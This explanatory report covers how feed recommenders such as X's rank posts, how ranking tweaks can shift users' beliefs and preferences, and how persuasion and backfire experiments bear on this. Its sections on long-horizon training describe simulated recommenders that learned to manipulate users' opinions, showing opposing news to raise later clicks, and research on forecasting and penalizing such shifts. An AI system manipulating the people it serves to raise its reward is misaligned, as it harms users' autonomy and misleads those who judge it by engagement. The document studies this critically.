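# Unforeseen side effects of recommender algorithms on users' beliefs and preferences

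## How a feed is ranked and what counts as a side effect

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for each user, usually by predicting how the user will react to them. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X all use such systems to fill the feed, the stream of posts or videos that a person scrolls through. The companies adjust these systems constantly. Many of the adjustments are tweaks, which are limited changes such as a new weight, a boost for some posts or a different ordering rule. A tweak usually has a modest aim, like more conversation or less spam. A side effect is a change in users or content that the makers of the tweak did not aim for. Some side effects change only what appears in the feed, such as a rise in misleading headlines. Others may change what people believe or like, and those changes last after people close the app.

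### From millions of posts to one screen

In his essay *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan (2023) argues that the large platforms' systems are more alike than different. This section uses the feed of X, formerly Twitter, as its example because X publishes much of its code. The steps below follow the documentation released with the code in May 2026 (X, 2026).

The system first gathers candidate posts. X takes them from accounts the user follows, if the posts are recent, and from strangers, if the posts resemble what the user has reacted to before. To find the strangers' posts, the system needs a user model, which is a simplified numerical picture of the user. This is often a list of numbers called an embedding. Every post gets a list of the same length. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, and a high total indicates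 a likely match.

Suppose the lists had only two entries, one for humour and one for information. A user at (0.9, 0.2) and a comedy clip at (0.8, 0.1) have a score of 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74. The same user and a lecture at (0.1, 0.9) have a score of 0.27, so the clip is the better candidate. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, and nobody labels them; training sets them to whatever numbers predict behaviour well. Filters also remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from blocked accounts. According to Narayanan, the gathering step typically leaves a few hundred candidates, because the next step is too slow to run on everything.

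A larger model then estimates how likely the user is to react to each candidate post in each of several ways. X's documentation lists fifteen reactions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a follow of the author, a tap on "not interested", a mute, a block and a report. Recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time is called engagement. None of the fifteen estimates is about whether the post is true or whether the user will be glad of it the next day. The predictions are accurate in aggregate but not very good for any one person. On most platforms, Narayanan notes, users engage with fewer than 1 per cent of the posts the system recommends, and on TikTok with a little over 5 per cent.

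Next the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight × P(reaction))

*X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) relays Business Insider's reading of the weights in X's code in August 2026: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply and about 20 for copying the post's link to share it. Hostile reactions have negative weights. The weights change often. In the thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick, an X user who goes through each code release with the help of an AI model, puts the weight for "not interested" at −43.2 in August and −55.72 in December, with three values in between. This is one enthusiast's reading, so the exact figures may not be reliable.

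The system sorts the candidates by score, with a few corrections. X lowers the scores of posts by an author who appears repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and finally checks for spam, violence and deleted posts. The user then sees the top of the list.

Recommendations change users' behaviour, and that behaviour becomes data that changes later recommendations. This cycle is called a feedback loop. X's model takes a user's recent history as an input each time it ranks, so an evening of angry replies can alter the next morning's feed. When engineers retrain a model on new records, the responses of many users change its predictions for everyone.

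### Two posts and one weight

An invented example shows how much can depend on a single weight. A feed ranks two posts, a holiday photo and a political argument, by P(like) + w × P(comment). The probabilities are much higher than real ones to keep the arithmetic easy to read.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score at w = 3 | Score at w = 5 | Score at w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
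| Argument | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

The photo leads by 0.15 on likes and trails by 0.03 on comments, so the two posts tie when the comment weight is 5 (0.03 × 5 = 0.15). Raising the weight from 3 to 4 doesn't change what this user sees, but raising it from 4.9 to 5.1 puts the argument on top. An engineer who wants livelier conversation could raise it from 3 to 6 and move the argument to the top without having thought about arguments.

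Other terms in the sum can undo the effect. Under X's August weights, a reply counted for ten likes, so w = 10 and the argument would win by 0.45 to 0.30. But a "not interested" at Mick's August figure cancelled about 86 likes. If the model gave the argument a 1 in 500 chance of drawing that response, and the photo none, the argument's score would fall by 0.17 to 0.28, below the photo's. An engineer therefore can't predict the outcome of a tweak from one weight alone, because it depends on the whole formula and on the posts in circulation.

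In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking weights to favour friends and family, but by Narayanan's account the change spread divisive posts instead. A reversal is any case where a change produces the opposite of its aim, whatever the cause. The backfire effect is narrower and occurs when a person's belief moves away from the message they were shown.

Side effects can also come from something the engineers left out. In July 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced "a small tweak" that made people's posts more visible to mutuals, the followers they follow back. In *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, Hutchinson (2026) quotes his explanation that data on mutual follows had been missing from the algorithm, friends had appeared less often among the replies, and the reply section had come to feel like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". Bier gave no measurements, but his account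 describes an unplanned change in the tone of conversations that came from the missing data.

### Beliefs, preferences, attitudes and behaviour

How much such a change matters depends on what it alters in the user. A belief is what a person takes to be true, for instance that crime rose last year. A preference is what a person likes or wants, which can differ from what they click. Attitudes towards groups are a separate category, since a voter can come to dislike the other party more without changing any factual belief. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Behaviour is what people do, and is the only one of the four that a platform records automatically.

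People finish stories they do not believe and reply to posts they detest, so engagement is not reliable evidence of what they believe or like. An estimated probability of a reply also does not distinguish delighted replies from furious ones. LampLighter (2026), in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More*, reposted a 404 Media report on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, according to which X's algorithm detects what users hate and shows them more of it. The engagement recorded for such a user would reflect what they dislike.

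Economists have long distinguished revealed preferences, which an observer infers from people's choices, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Recommenders rely mostly on revealed preferences. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a call for joint research across disciplines, reports that companies have largely stopped using users' own ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. Engineers at YouTube explained in 2016 that they trained on completed views rather than thumbs-ups or survey answers because there were orders of magnitude more views to learn from. Narayanan objects that quick, half-automatic reactions are a poor guide to what people would choose on reflection. He gives the example of a TikTok user who swipes past a doctor's reminder about flu shots and lingers on an angry video that she later regrets watching. Stated preferences have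 weaknesses too, since people forget, and some give the answer that makes them look good.

In *From “Filter Bubbles”, “Echo Chambers”, and “Rabbit Holes” to “Feedback Loops”*, Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2023) propose that researchers separately measure what users engage with, what the system shows them, and what they think. Much of the literature on "filter bubbles" measures only the first two. Showing that a feed has become one-sided does not establish that anyone's mind has changed, and the three researchers insist that a change in users' views needs its own test.

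### What a changed click can mean

Suppose a man clicks on 2 gardening videos in January and 20 in March. The videos may have caused a preference shift, a lasting change in what a user likes or wants. Or he may have loved gardening for years and the system took two months to detect it, so only the user model changed. The platform may also have shown more gardening videos to everybody in spring. If he saw 20 in January and 200 in March, he clicked on one in ten both times.

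The two posts from the earlier example illustrate the same point with many users. If 1,000 users each see only the top post, then at w = 3 they see the photo, which draws about 200 likes and 10 comments. At w = 6 they see the argument, which draws about 50 likes and 40 comments. The company's statistics would show four times as many comments and a quarter as many likes, even though no user's tastes had changed.

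*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds the possibility that users have learned to behave in ways that raise the measure the system optimizes. Somebody who notices that sharp replies attract attention may write more of them without enjoying it. The paper argues that when a system keeps learning while people use it, an observer has trouble telling whether users have learned such behavior, their preferences have really changed, or the system has learned more about preferences that stayed the same.

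Click records alone seldom show whether a change to the recommender altered users' preferences or only the items they saw. To find out, researchers can ask users directly, or offer the same set of items to users who had the change and users who did not. They also need a baseline, because tastes drift on their own. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) therefore compares a user's preferences under a given recommender with an estimate of how they would have developed without it. The paper also points out that companies can overlook shifts in preferences because standard engagement metrics don't account for them. A system that completely overwrote a user's tastes would still appear to perform well as long as the user stayed engaged.

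### How a tweak can reach a mind

The tweak affects users most directly by changing which posts they see. Reading those posts may give them a new belief or a worse opinion of somebody. This can begin with the first session, and it may stop when the engineers withdraw the tweak.

When a user discovers an account through a boosted post and follows it, that account's posts remain candidates for the user's feed after the boost ends. The boost has changed which accounts the user follows, and switching it off does not undo that.

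The recommender itself can also change. If a boost leads people to watch more videos of some kind, those views become evidence of taste in the next round of training, and the system may keep recommending such videos after the boost ends. This feedback loop can enlarge a small initial effect. Stray and colleagues expect such loops to level off at some point, because people have only so many hours, platforms build variety into their feeds, and friends and family also have influence. They judge that each link in the loop probably exists, but that the effects are often small and depend on the setting.

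Creators also adapt to how a feed is ranked. Until 2012 YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualized preview images spread across the site. On TikTok, clips under 15 seconds remained dominant even after the company lifted its limit on length. Narayanan suggests one reason is that watching a video to the end is a strong signal in TikTok's ranking. When creators adapt to a ranking change, they change the posts available to everyone, including people whose own feeds are still ranked the old way. Creators adapt slowly, retraining can be slow too, and many company tests end before either process has finished.

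### Measuring an effect

To learn whether a change to the ranking affects users, researchers randomly assign some users to the new ranking and keep the rest on the old one. With enough people, the two groups start out nearly alike in age, politics and taste, so a later difference between them comes from the new ranking or from luck. Platforms run these comparisons, called A/B tests, all the time. Researchers usually report the estimated effect with a 95 per cent confidence interval, which is a range of plausible values. If the range includes zero, the data are consistent with the new ranking having no effect. The method assumes that one user's ranking does not affect other users. Creators who adapt their posts to the new ranking break this assumption, because both groups see those posts.

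The intention-to-treat effect is the average difference in outcome between everyone randomly assigned to a change and everyone not assigned, whether or not they received it. Suppose researchers assign 1,000 people to a new feed. 600 keep it and move by 5 points on an attitude scale, while 400 switch back and do not move. If the unassigned group does not move either, the intention-to-treat effect is 3 points. Leaving out the 400 would raise the estimate but make the comparison less reliable, because people who keep a new feed may differ from people who abandon it.

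A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. If the share of political posts in a feed goes from 20 to 25 per cent, it has risen by 5 percentage points, or by 25 per cent of its former level. Reports that confuse the two can make this result look five times as large.

Researchers usually measure affective polarization with the feeling thermometer, a survey question in which people rate a group from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm), with 50 as neutral. Someone who rates their own party 75 and the other party 25 has a gap of 50. If a new feed raises the second rating to 27, the gap narrows to 48.

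Studies use different scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much people differ on a scale. If ratings of the other party have an SD of 20 degrees, a rise of 2 degrees is 0.1 SD. On a bell-shaped distribution, that would move a person from the middle to about the 54th percentile. A simple experiment needs around 1,600 people in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of that size.

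## What mathematical models and simulations predict

Researchers use equations and computer simulations to study how users' opinions and feeds change each other, because nobody can watch this happen step by step on a real platform. They can read every simulated user's opinion at every moment. These models can show that a side effect is possible and how it would come about, but its predicted size depends on numbers that the modellers mostly choose themselves.

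### A rule for changing an opinion

Most models place an opinion on a line, for instance from −1 (firmly against a policy) to 1 (firmly for it). Each item the user sees also has a position on the line, and the opinion moves part of the way towards it:

x′ = x + η(c − x)

Here x is the user's opinion before seeing the item, x′ is the opinion afterwards, and c is the item's position. η (eta) measures how strongly the item pulls the user's opinion towards its position. At η = 0 the item has no effect, and at η = 1 the user adopts its position.

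Suppose η is 0.05 and the recommender always picks items 0.2 beyond the user's current view. Each item then moves the user by 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. A user who starts at 0 is at 0.01 after the first item, so the second item is at 0.21. After 50 items the user has reached 0.5, halfway to the extreme, though each step was too small for any survey to detect. A recommender that treats opinions as fixed would compare all 50 items with a user at 0 and predict no change.

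The size of the drift depends on η. When η is 0.001, the same 50 items move the user by only 0.01. The drift also depends on whether anything pulls the user back. Many models include a pull towards the user's starting opinion, an idea from the Friedkin–Johnsen model of 1990. If that pull is as strong as the item's, the user in the example never gets past 0.2, however many items follow.

### How clicks can separate similar users

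The tutorial *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) uses the basic rule on a scale from 0 to 1. Its recommender shows items at 1 to everyone above 0.5 and items at 0 to everyone else. With a pull of 0.05, a user who starts at 0.51 reaches about 0.89 after 30 items, while a user who starts at 0.49 falls to about 0.11. They end far apart because they started on opposite sides of 0.5, so the recommender showed them opposite items.

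The tutorial's simplest remedy is to replace some recommendations with random ones. If one item in five is random, a user whose opinion is above 0.5 sees items that average 0.9 instead of 1, and the user's opinion hovers around 0.9. In simulations with 100 users and 30 steps, more randomness reduced both polarization and engagement. That trade-off follows largely from the assumption that people engage more with items they agree with. De Pasquale and colleagues acknowledge that people also engage with content that enrages them.

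The tutorial's recommender has access to each user's opinion, which a real one doesn't. An earlier paper, *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations* (Rossi, Polderman and Frasca, 2019), models a news site that records only clicks. The site offers one user articles whose position is either for (+1) or against (−1) a policy. The user's next opinion is a weighted average of the initial opinion, the current opinion and the latest article's position. The chance of a click is ½ + ½ × opinion × position, so a user with an opinion of 0.3 clicks on 65 per cent of the articles for the policy and 35 per cent of those against it. After trying one article of each kind, the site usually shows the kind with the better click record, and occasionally the other.

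In one set of simulations, the user starts at 0.3 and the three weights are 0.15, 0.70 and 0.15. The table shows the long-run averages that the paper's formulas give for these values.

| How often the site goes against the click record | Opinion if the site settles on "for" | Click rate | Opinion if the site settles on "against" | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.60 | 77% | −0.30 | 63.5% |
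| 25% | 0.40 | 60% | −0.10 | 52.5% |
| 50% (random feed) | 0.15 | 50% | 0.15 | 50% |

When a site bases its recommendations closely on a user's clicks, someone who mildly supports a position can become a strong supporter or an opponent. Early clicks are partly random, and a few on opposing content can lead the site to recommend more of it. The user's opinion then shifts in that direction, which reinforces the recommendations. The simulations produced both outcomes from the same starting point. Users with stronger initial opinions, or a stronger attachment to them, were more likely to get a feed that matched those opinions.

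The table also shows why a company might be slow to correct the problem. When the recommender goes against the click record more often, the user's opinion ends up closer to the random-feed result, but the user clicks less. The random feed also shifts the user's opinion, from 0.3 to 0.15, because half its articles oppose the policy, so the choice of baseline affects how large the recommender's influence appears.

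Rossi and colleagues assume that a headline influences the user whether or not the user clicks on it. They call this assumption conservative because a user influenced only by the articles they clicked on would become more one-sided. The model leaves out the influence of friends, and its articles take only two positions, both extreme. Later models change these assumptions and sometimes produce different results.

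### More users and more positions

Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated 500 users who each scrolled through 1,000 TikTok-style recommendations. Users could like, dislike or ignore each item, and the more of it they watched, the more it influenced them. The recommender scored items by the user's own likes and viewing time and by the items' recent popularity among all users. One setting controlled how strictly the recommender kept to the highest-scoring items.

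With 21 available positions and a strict recommender, a population that started out mostly neutral became more extreme. The average squared distance from neutral rose by about 69 per cent, so a typical user went from about 0.38 to about 0.49 on a scale where 1 is the extreme. The spread of opinions around the average rose by about 34 per cent. A population that was already polarized became slightly less extreme under the same range of settings.

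Part of this result comes from the formula for viewing time, under which a user at 0.2 watches about 55 per cent of an item at 0.2 but 73 per cent of an item at 1, provided both items are on the user's side of the issue. Stronger content therefore holds attention better by assumption. Likes counteract this, because users mostly like items close to their own view.

The number of available positions mattered even more. When the recommender could offer only the two extremes, both populations became highly polarized. With a single neutral item added, that item went viral and opinions gathered around the middle. With 11 or more positions, most users found an item close to their existing opinion and changed little. These runs used a less strict recommender than the one that made the neutral population more extreme, so variety alone doesn't guarantee stability.

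*Modelling the Closed Loop Between a Personalised Recommender System*, a short conference paper by Davidson and Ye from December 2025, simulates a recommender that scores items partly by popularity. Giving popularity more than half the weight in the score reduced polarization, because one mild item then spread to nearly everyone. An engineer who raised that weight to get more likes would have unintentionally reduced polarization in the simulated population. The benefit depends on which item spreads. Davidson and Ye expect that a viral extreme item would radicalize users, although this never happened in their simulations.

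Davidson and Ye leave comparison with real data to future work. The Friedkin–Johnsen model has extensive empirical support as an account of social influence, but that evidence doesn't establish how strongly a recommended video affects a user's opinion. Their main simulations give a user's initial opinion only a tenth of the weight in each update. When they raised that weight to eight tenths, they found similar patterns but a much smaller impact.

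### Users who notice the drift

People may also resist changes to their opinions. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) cites surveys in which users report choosing content strategically, and models a user who remembers their original opinion. Whenever the user's current opinion is further from the original than they tolerate, they divide their probability of clicking by a fixed number, such as 2. In this model, unlike that of Rossi and colleagues, an item directly affects the user's opinion only if they click on it.

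Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would move the user's opinion beyond the tolerated distance, the probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. This result is partly built into their rule, which lets the probability fall but never rise. A user without friends then returns to the original opinion, but a user with friends does not, because the friends keep clicking and pass the influence on.

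Under their equations, recommendations can shift the opinion of a user who no longer clicks on them, through friends who still do. Suppose everyone's opinion starts at 0 and the platform always recommends items at 1. Clickers give a weight of 0.4 to their initial opinion, 0.3 to their friends' opinions and 0.3 to the item. Friends who click on everything settle at about 0.43. A user who has stopped clicking, and weights their initial opinion and their friends' opinions in the same 4:3 ratio, settles at about 0.18.

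A researcher who compared these two kinds of user would estimate the feed's effect as the difference between them, 0.25, although the clickers have moved by 0.43. Randomized experiments on connected users can underestimate an effect in the same way if people on the new feed influence friends on the old one.

Whether withdrawal is worthwhile depends on how much the user values keeping an opinion compared with enjoying the content. The analysis covers a single cautious user among people who click on everything, and assumes this user doesn't influence them. It therefore can't predict what would happen if many people became cautious and the platform responded.

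These simulated users all follow fixed equations. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) argues that such rules miss how conversation in ordinary language affects opinions, and it uses language models as the simulated users instead. This makes the exchanges more lifelike, but it replaces one unknown, how strongly an item influences a user, with another, how closely a language model's changes of opinion resemble a person's.

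### Stable averages and changing individuals

Four users might hold opinions of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Some months later, their opinions are −0.2, −0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, respectively. Every user has moved by 0.4, but an anonymous survey would find the same four answers as before, with the same average of 0 and the same spread.

*The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Opinion Dynamics* (Lanzetti, Dörfler and Pagan, 2023) proved that a recommender can change individual opinions in a large population while leaving their overall distribution the same. In the paper's example, opinions follow a bell curve. For each user, the recommender draws one item at random from an identical bell curve and shows it to them forever. If users have no attachment to their initial opinions, each ends up at the position of their item. The distribution of opinions is then the same as at the start, although the typical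 user has moved by about 1.4 standard deviations.

Changes in users' opinions are easier for an outside observer to detect when users stay attached to their initial opinions. If the initial opinion has half the weight in a user's final opinion, the typical user's opinion moves by about 0.7 standard deviations, but the spread of opinions also shrinks to about 70% of its original size, which a good survey would detect.

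The recommender in the proof never reacts to the user, so it is hardly personalized. In the simulations, the recommender tried a new item at regular intervals and kept recommending whichever item had received the best response. When users had little attachment to their initial opinions, the settings that changed individuals' opinions most tended to change the population least, but this pattern weakened as attachment grew.

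Lanzetti and colleagues extended a model by Rossi and colleagues that had produced extreme opinions, but their findings differed. Davidson and Ye's results suggest that this is because the site in Rossi's model could offer only two extreme positions, while the recommender in Lanzetti's model could offer any position.

Repeated surveys of different people can't detect such movements, and comparing the average opinions of two experimental groups can miss them too, because moves in opposite directions cancel out. Researchers would need to interview the same people before and after the experiment and check whether individuals on the new feed moved more than those on the old one.

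Recommender algorithms can also shift the average view on a platform by changing who uses it, even if nobody changes their mind. De Pasquale and colleagues model a platform with 1,000 users in two groups of almost equal size. At each step, members of one group have a 50 per cent chance of receiving a recommendation and members of the other a 40 per cent chance. Anyone who doesn't receive one leaves and is replaced by a newcomer. Newcomers tend to resemble the people already there, so the less favoured group shrinks to a small minority. If the two groups held different views, the platform's average view would move towards that of the favoured group.

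### Why long-horizon training can reward changing the user

A recommender that ranks each post by the immediate reactions it will probably draw is called myopic because it ignores later effects. Engineers can instead train a recommender to maximize engagement over a session or several months, usually through reinforcement learning. In this method, software tries different actions and adjusts towards those that lead to the highest total reward.

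Training of this kind gives an early recommendation credit for later clicks. Some early recommendations lead to more clicks because they uncover an interest the user already had. Others might do so by making the user easier to please. Because the reward counts only clicks, training can strengthen both kinds of recommendation, even if the engineers don't intend to change users or know that it is happening.

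In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) introduced the term "user tampering" for when a recommender raises long-term engagement by manipulating users' opinions. They tested the idea with five simulated users, each of whom received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing news sources. The strongly left-wing user, for example, at first clicked on 40 per cent of left-wing items and 10 per cent of the others. They also assumed that each item from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on items from their own side later, up to a 75 per cent chance.

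By a rough calculation, showing this user 30 left-wing items would yield 30 × 0.4 = 12 clicks if the user doesn't change. Suppose instead that the recommender first shows ten right-wing items, and that these are enough to bring the user to the limit. Those ten yield about 1 click, and the remaining 20 left-wing items then yield 20 × 0.75 = 15, for a total of about 16. A myopic recommender would never begin this sequence, because the first ten items yield fewer clicks than left-wing items would.

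The trained recommender found such a strategy. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing items. It then switched mainly to right-wing items, despite the low immediate reward, and later benefited from the users' stronger attachment to their own side. It exploited every other user except the centrist in a similar way.

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between a recommender that could learn to tamper with users' opinions and one that does. A recommender could learn to tamper as long as it has some influence over those opinions and using it increases its reward. It actually tampers only if it recommends different items than it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on opinions. Researchers can make that comparison in a simulation, but not on a live platform, where they can't remove the effect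 of recommendations on opinions.

This strategy gains extra clicks only if opposing content drives people further towards their own side, an assumption that persuasion experiments can test. Even if the assumption is wrong, the incentive to change users would remain wherever some other change in them raised engagement.

One proposed safeguard is to reward the recommender according to a model of what the user liked at the start, so that it gains nothing by changing the user's preferences. But Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that someone who develops an interest in politics independently of the recommender would keep getting a feed designed for their old interests.

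### Forecasting and penalizing preference shifts

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, by Micah Carroll and three colleagues, proposes a procedure that companies could follow. Before launching a new recommender, a company would forecast how the system would change users' preferences, then penalize changes that differ too much from ones the company considers safe. As reference points for safety, the paper uses users' initial preferences and the preferences they would develop without a recommender, which the researchers approximate with a feed of randomly chosen items.

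The researchers tested the method on simulated users whose preferences they could read directly. They represented each preference and each item as a direction on a circle. An item was worth most to a user when the two directions matched, nothing when they were at right angles, and had negative value when they were opposed. Users' preferences started near 130 degrees and gradually shifted to suit what the users expected to see. The researchers also made users' choices more predictable when their preferences were near 80 or 270 degrees, so that a recommender could get more engagement from them.

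The long-horizon recommender strongly shifted users' preferences away from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The myopic recommender had a similar but weaker effect. The table gives the total value of the items users chose, averaged over 1,000 simulated histories and evaluated under three sets of preferences.

| Training | Judged by current preferences (engagement) | Judged by initial preferences | Judged by random-feed preferences | Sum |
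|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalized long-horizon recommender had the highest engagement of the four. But the items its users chose would have had almost no value to them under their initial preferences, and negative value under the preferences they would have developed with a random feed.

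The penalty adds the second and third scores to the training goal with equal weight. The recommender then does best by offering items that the user values now, would have valued at the start and would have valued under the random feed. With the penalty, users stayed much closer to both reference points. The paper describes the loss in engagement as slight, though engagement fell by about 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28. It was about 8 per cent lower than with the ordinary myopic recommender.

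A real company can't look up its users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also tested whether a neural network could infer them. They generated 10,000 ten-step histories and trained the network on 7,500 of them, giving it only the items on offer and the choices users made. The network estimates a user's current preferences and predicts the next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, the researchers added the predicted choice to the history as if it had happened, then repeated this for the next step. The network's estimates were almost as accurate as those calculated from the simulation's true rules.

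The learned model's forecasts were less reliable for the more harmful recommender, where a company would most need them. The model predicted a combined score of 7.17 for an unpenalized long-horizon recommender trained inside it, but the true score with the simulated users was 3.36, so the model greatly understated the harm. For the penalized recommender, the predicted score was 15.15 and the true score was 15.52. The model still ranked the two recommenders correctly.

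The researchers say they designed the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would act on its incentive to shift preferences, and that recommenders in some real settings may not do so. The method also requires an assumption about how preferences determine choices, although the estimates stayed fairly accurate in tests where this assumption was slightly wrong. The penalty discourages any change outside the two reference points, including changes that users would welcome.

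*Constructive Alignment* (2026) uses the comparison with a baseline and proposes two limits on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, one for the total shift and one for each step. In the 50-item example, a limit of 0.02 per step would allow every item, since each moves the user by only 0.01, so a limit on the total is also needed to stop the drift to 0.5. According to the paper, the right baseline depends on a person's culture and stage of development, so somebody still has to choose it.

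Including good aims in the formula a recommender optimizes may not be enough either. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) models recommendations as a way to steer opinions in a network, chosen to minimize a stated cost. Whether the resulting system is well-behaved depends on a mathematical positivity condition. If the condition fails, optimal recommendations can still leave opinions unstable, and in some cases no optimal recommendation exists. An engineer who adds a diversity bonus or an engagement term would therefore have to check the combined formula, even if each part seemed reasonable alone.

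### How much long-horizon training platforms use

How much these incentives matter depends on how companies train their systems, and published accounts of that training differ. Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote that Facebook and other large platforms had already begun to use reinforcement learning. In May 2026, De Pasquale and colleagues described such methods as largely experimental and not yet in wide use.

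A company can pursue long-term engagement without using reinforcement learning to control the whole feed. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes how Pinterest's engineers trained models to predict what follows a recommendation, including deeper engagement later in the session. They then balanced those predictions against immediate engagement when ranking. Live A/B tests showed consistent gains in measures of engagement and retention, and Pinterest has since added the method to several parts of its service.

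One of the rewards Pinterest gives its recommender is for users who start using the service for things outside their established interests. The reported gains don't show whether these users acquired new tastes or found things they would already have liked.

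## The backfire effect in persuasion experiments

Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed in their simulation that news from the other side strengthens users' attachment to their own side, so their simulated recommender gained clicks by showing users opposing news first. Critics of "more balanced" feeds worry that real users react the same way. If they do, a company that adds opposing views or fact-checks to a feed to reduce disagreement will increase it instead.

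According to the review *Opinion dynamics* (2025), psychologists in the 1950s and 1960s described people's views moving away from a message and called this a "contrast effect" or "boomerang effect". The name "backfire effect" and much of the current argument about it come from experiments on a few hundred American students.

### The experiments that named the effect

In *When Corrections Fail*, Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave mock news articles, assembled from real text where possible, to undergraduates at a Catholic university in the Midwest. Each article quoted a politician's misleading claim. Some students, chosen at random, got a version that also corrected the claim. Everyone then rated their agreement with the false claim on a five-point scale.

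In the first experiment, in autumn 2005, 130 students read President Bush's defence of the Iraq war. The correction cited an official report that Iraq had no stockpiles of banned weapons just before the invasion. In spring 2006 the researchers ran further tests on 197 students, including one on the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue. The table shows the share of students who agreed with each false claim.

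| False claim | Students | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq had the weapons | 33 conservatives | 32% | 64% |
| Iraq had the weapons | 97 others | 22% | 13% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue | 60 conservatives | 36% | 67% |
| Tax cuts raised revenue | 136 others | 31% | 28% |

Nyhan and Reifler suggested that people who dislike a correction mentally argue against it and, if they argue hard enough, end up with more reasons for their original belief. Distrust of the press seemed a weaker explanation, because a distrustful reader could ignore the correction. Whether the article was attributed to the *New York Times* or Fox News also made no detectable difference in the 2006 tests.

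The groups were so small that, if the 33 conservatives in the Iraq test were divided about evenly between the two versions, the answers of about five people account for the whole difference. The result did not recur when the researchers ran a simpler version of the Iraq test in 2006. The correction then made conservatives less likely to believe in the weapons, perhaps because the Bush administration had by then moved away from that argument for the war, or because the question was clearer. In a test of a false claim that appealed to liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research, the correction worked on centrists and conservatives but had no significant effect on liberals, who resisted it without becoming more likely to believe the claim.

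### Larger tests and unreliable questions

Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues in five experiments with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarized topics where they would expect backfire, and reused the original Iraq article, but no correction produced the effect. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) notes in its summary of this research that beliefs generally moved towards the facts.

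Nyhan himself came to agree. In Nyhan (2021), *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, he calls backfire "extremely rare in practice" and describes how journalists and other researchers made claims that went well beyond the 2010 result. Before that, he and Reifler had worked with the researchers who ran the large replication to test a correction of Donald Trump's claims about crime. The correction reduced false beliefs among supporters of both presidential candidates.

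Some reported backfire effects may have come from poor survey questions. People often give a slightly different answer when asked the same question again, even if their belief has not changed. When a study relies on one question and a small subgroup, chance alone can produce a large swing in either direction. A 2020 review found that 81 per cent of reported backfire effects rested on a single measure, according to The Logic of Science's blog post *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026).

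In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability* (2022), Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues tested this explanation. Participants rated false statements, read corrections and rated the statements again three weeks later, while a control group received no corrections. The statements whose corrections seemed to backfire most tended to be the ones that people rated inconsistently even without corrections.

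Researchers have also tested whether a correction can backfire by repeating the myth and so making it more familiar. Repetition does make claims seem truer, but *Misinformation reminders enhance belief updating and memory for corrections* reports that attempts to replicate this backfire effect have failed. A platform that labels a false post therefore has little reason to fear that quoting the claim will spread the belief.

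### How well corrections work

Recent disagreement is mostly about how much corrections help. In a 2023 meta-analysis that pooled 75 studies on false claims about science, Chan and Albarracín found that corrections had an average benefit of 0.11 SD, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. They concluded that debunking had not succeeded on average. Butler, DeGutis and colleagues disputed that conclusion in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025). In *Reply to corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), Chan and Albarracín put the correction effect itself at 0.39 SD and distinguished it from the persistence of misinformation.

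The distinction depends on the comparison group. Suppose people who never saw a false claim rate it 30 out of 100 for truth, people who saw only the claim rate it 60, and people who saw the claim and a correction rate it 45. The correction lowered belief by 15 points compared with no correction, but belief is still 15 points higher than among people who never saw the claim. An average that mixes the two comparisons could be zero even though the correction removed half of the claim's effect.

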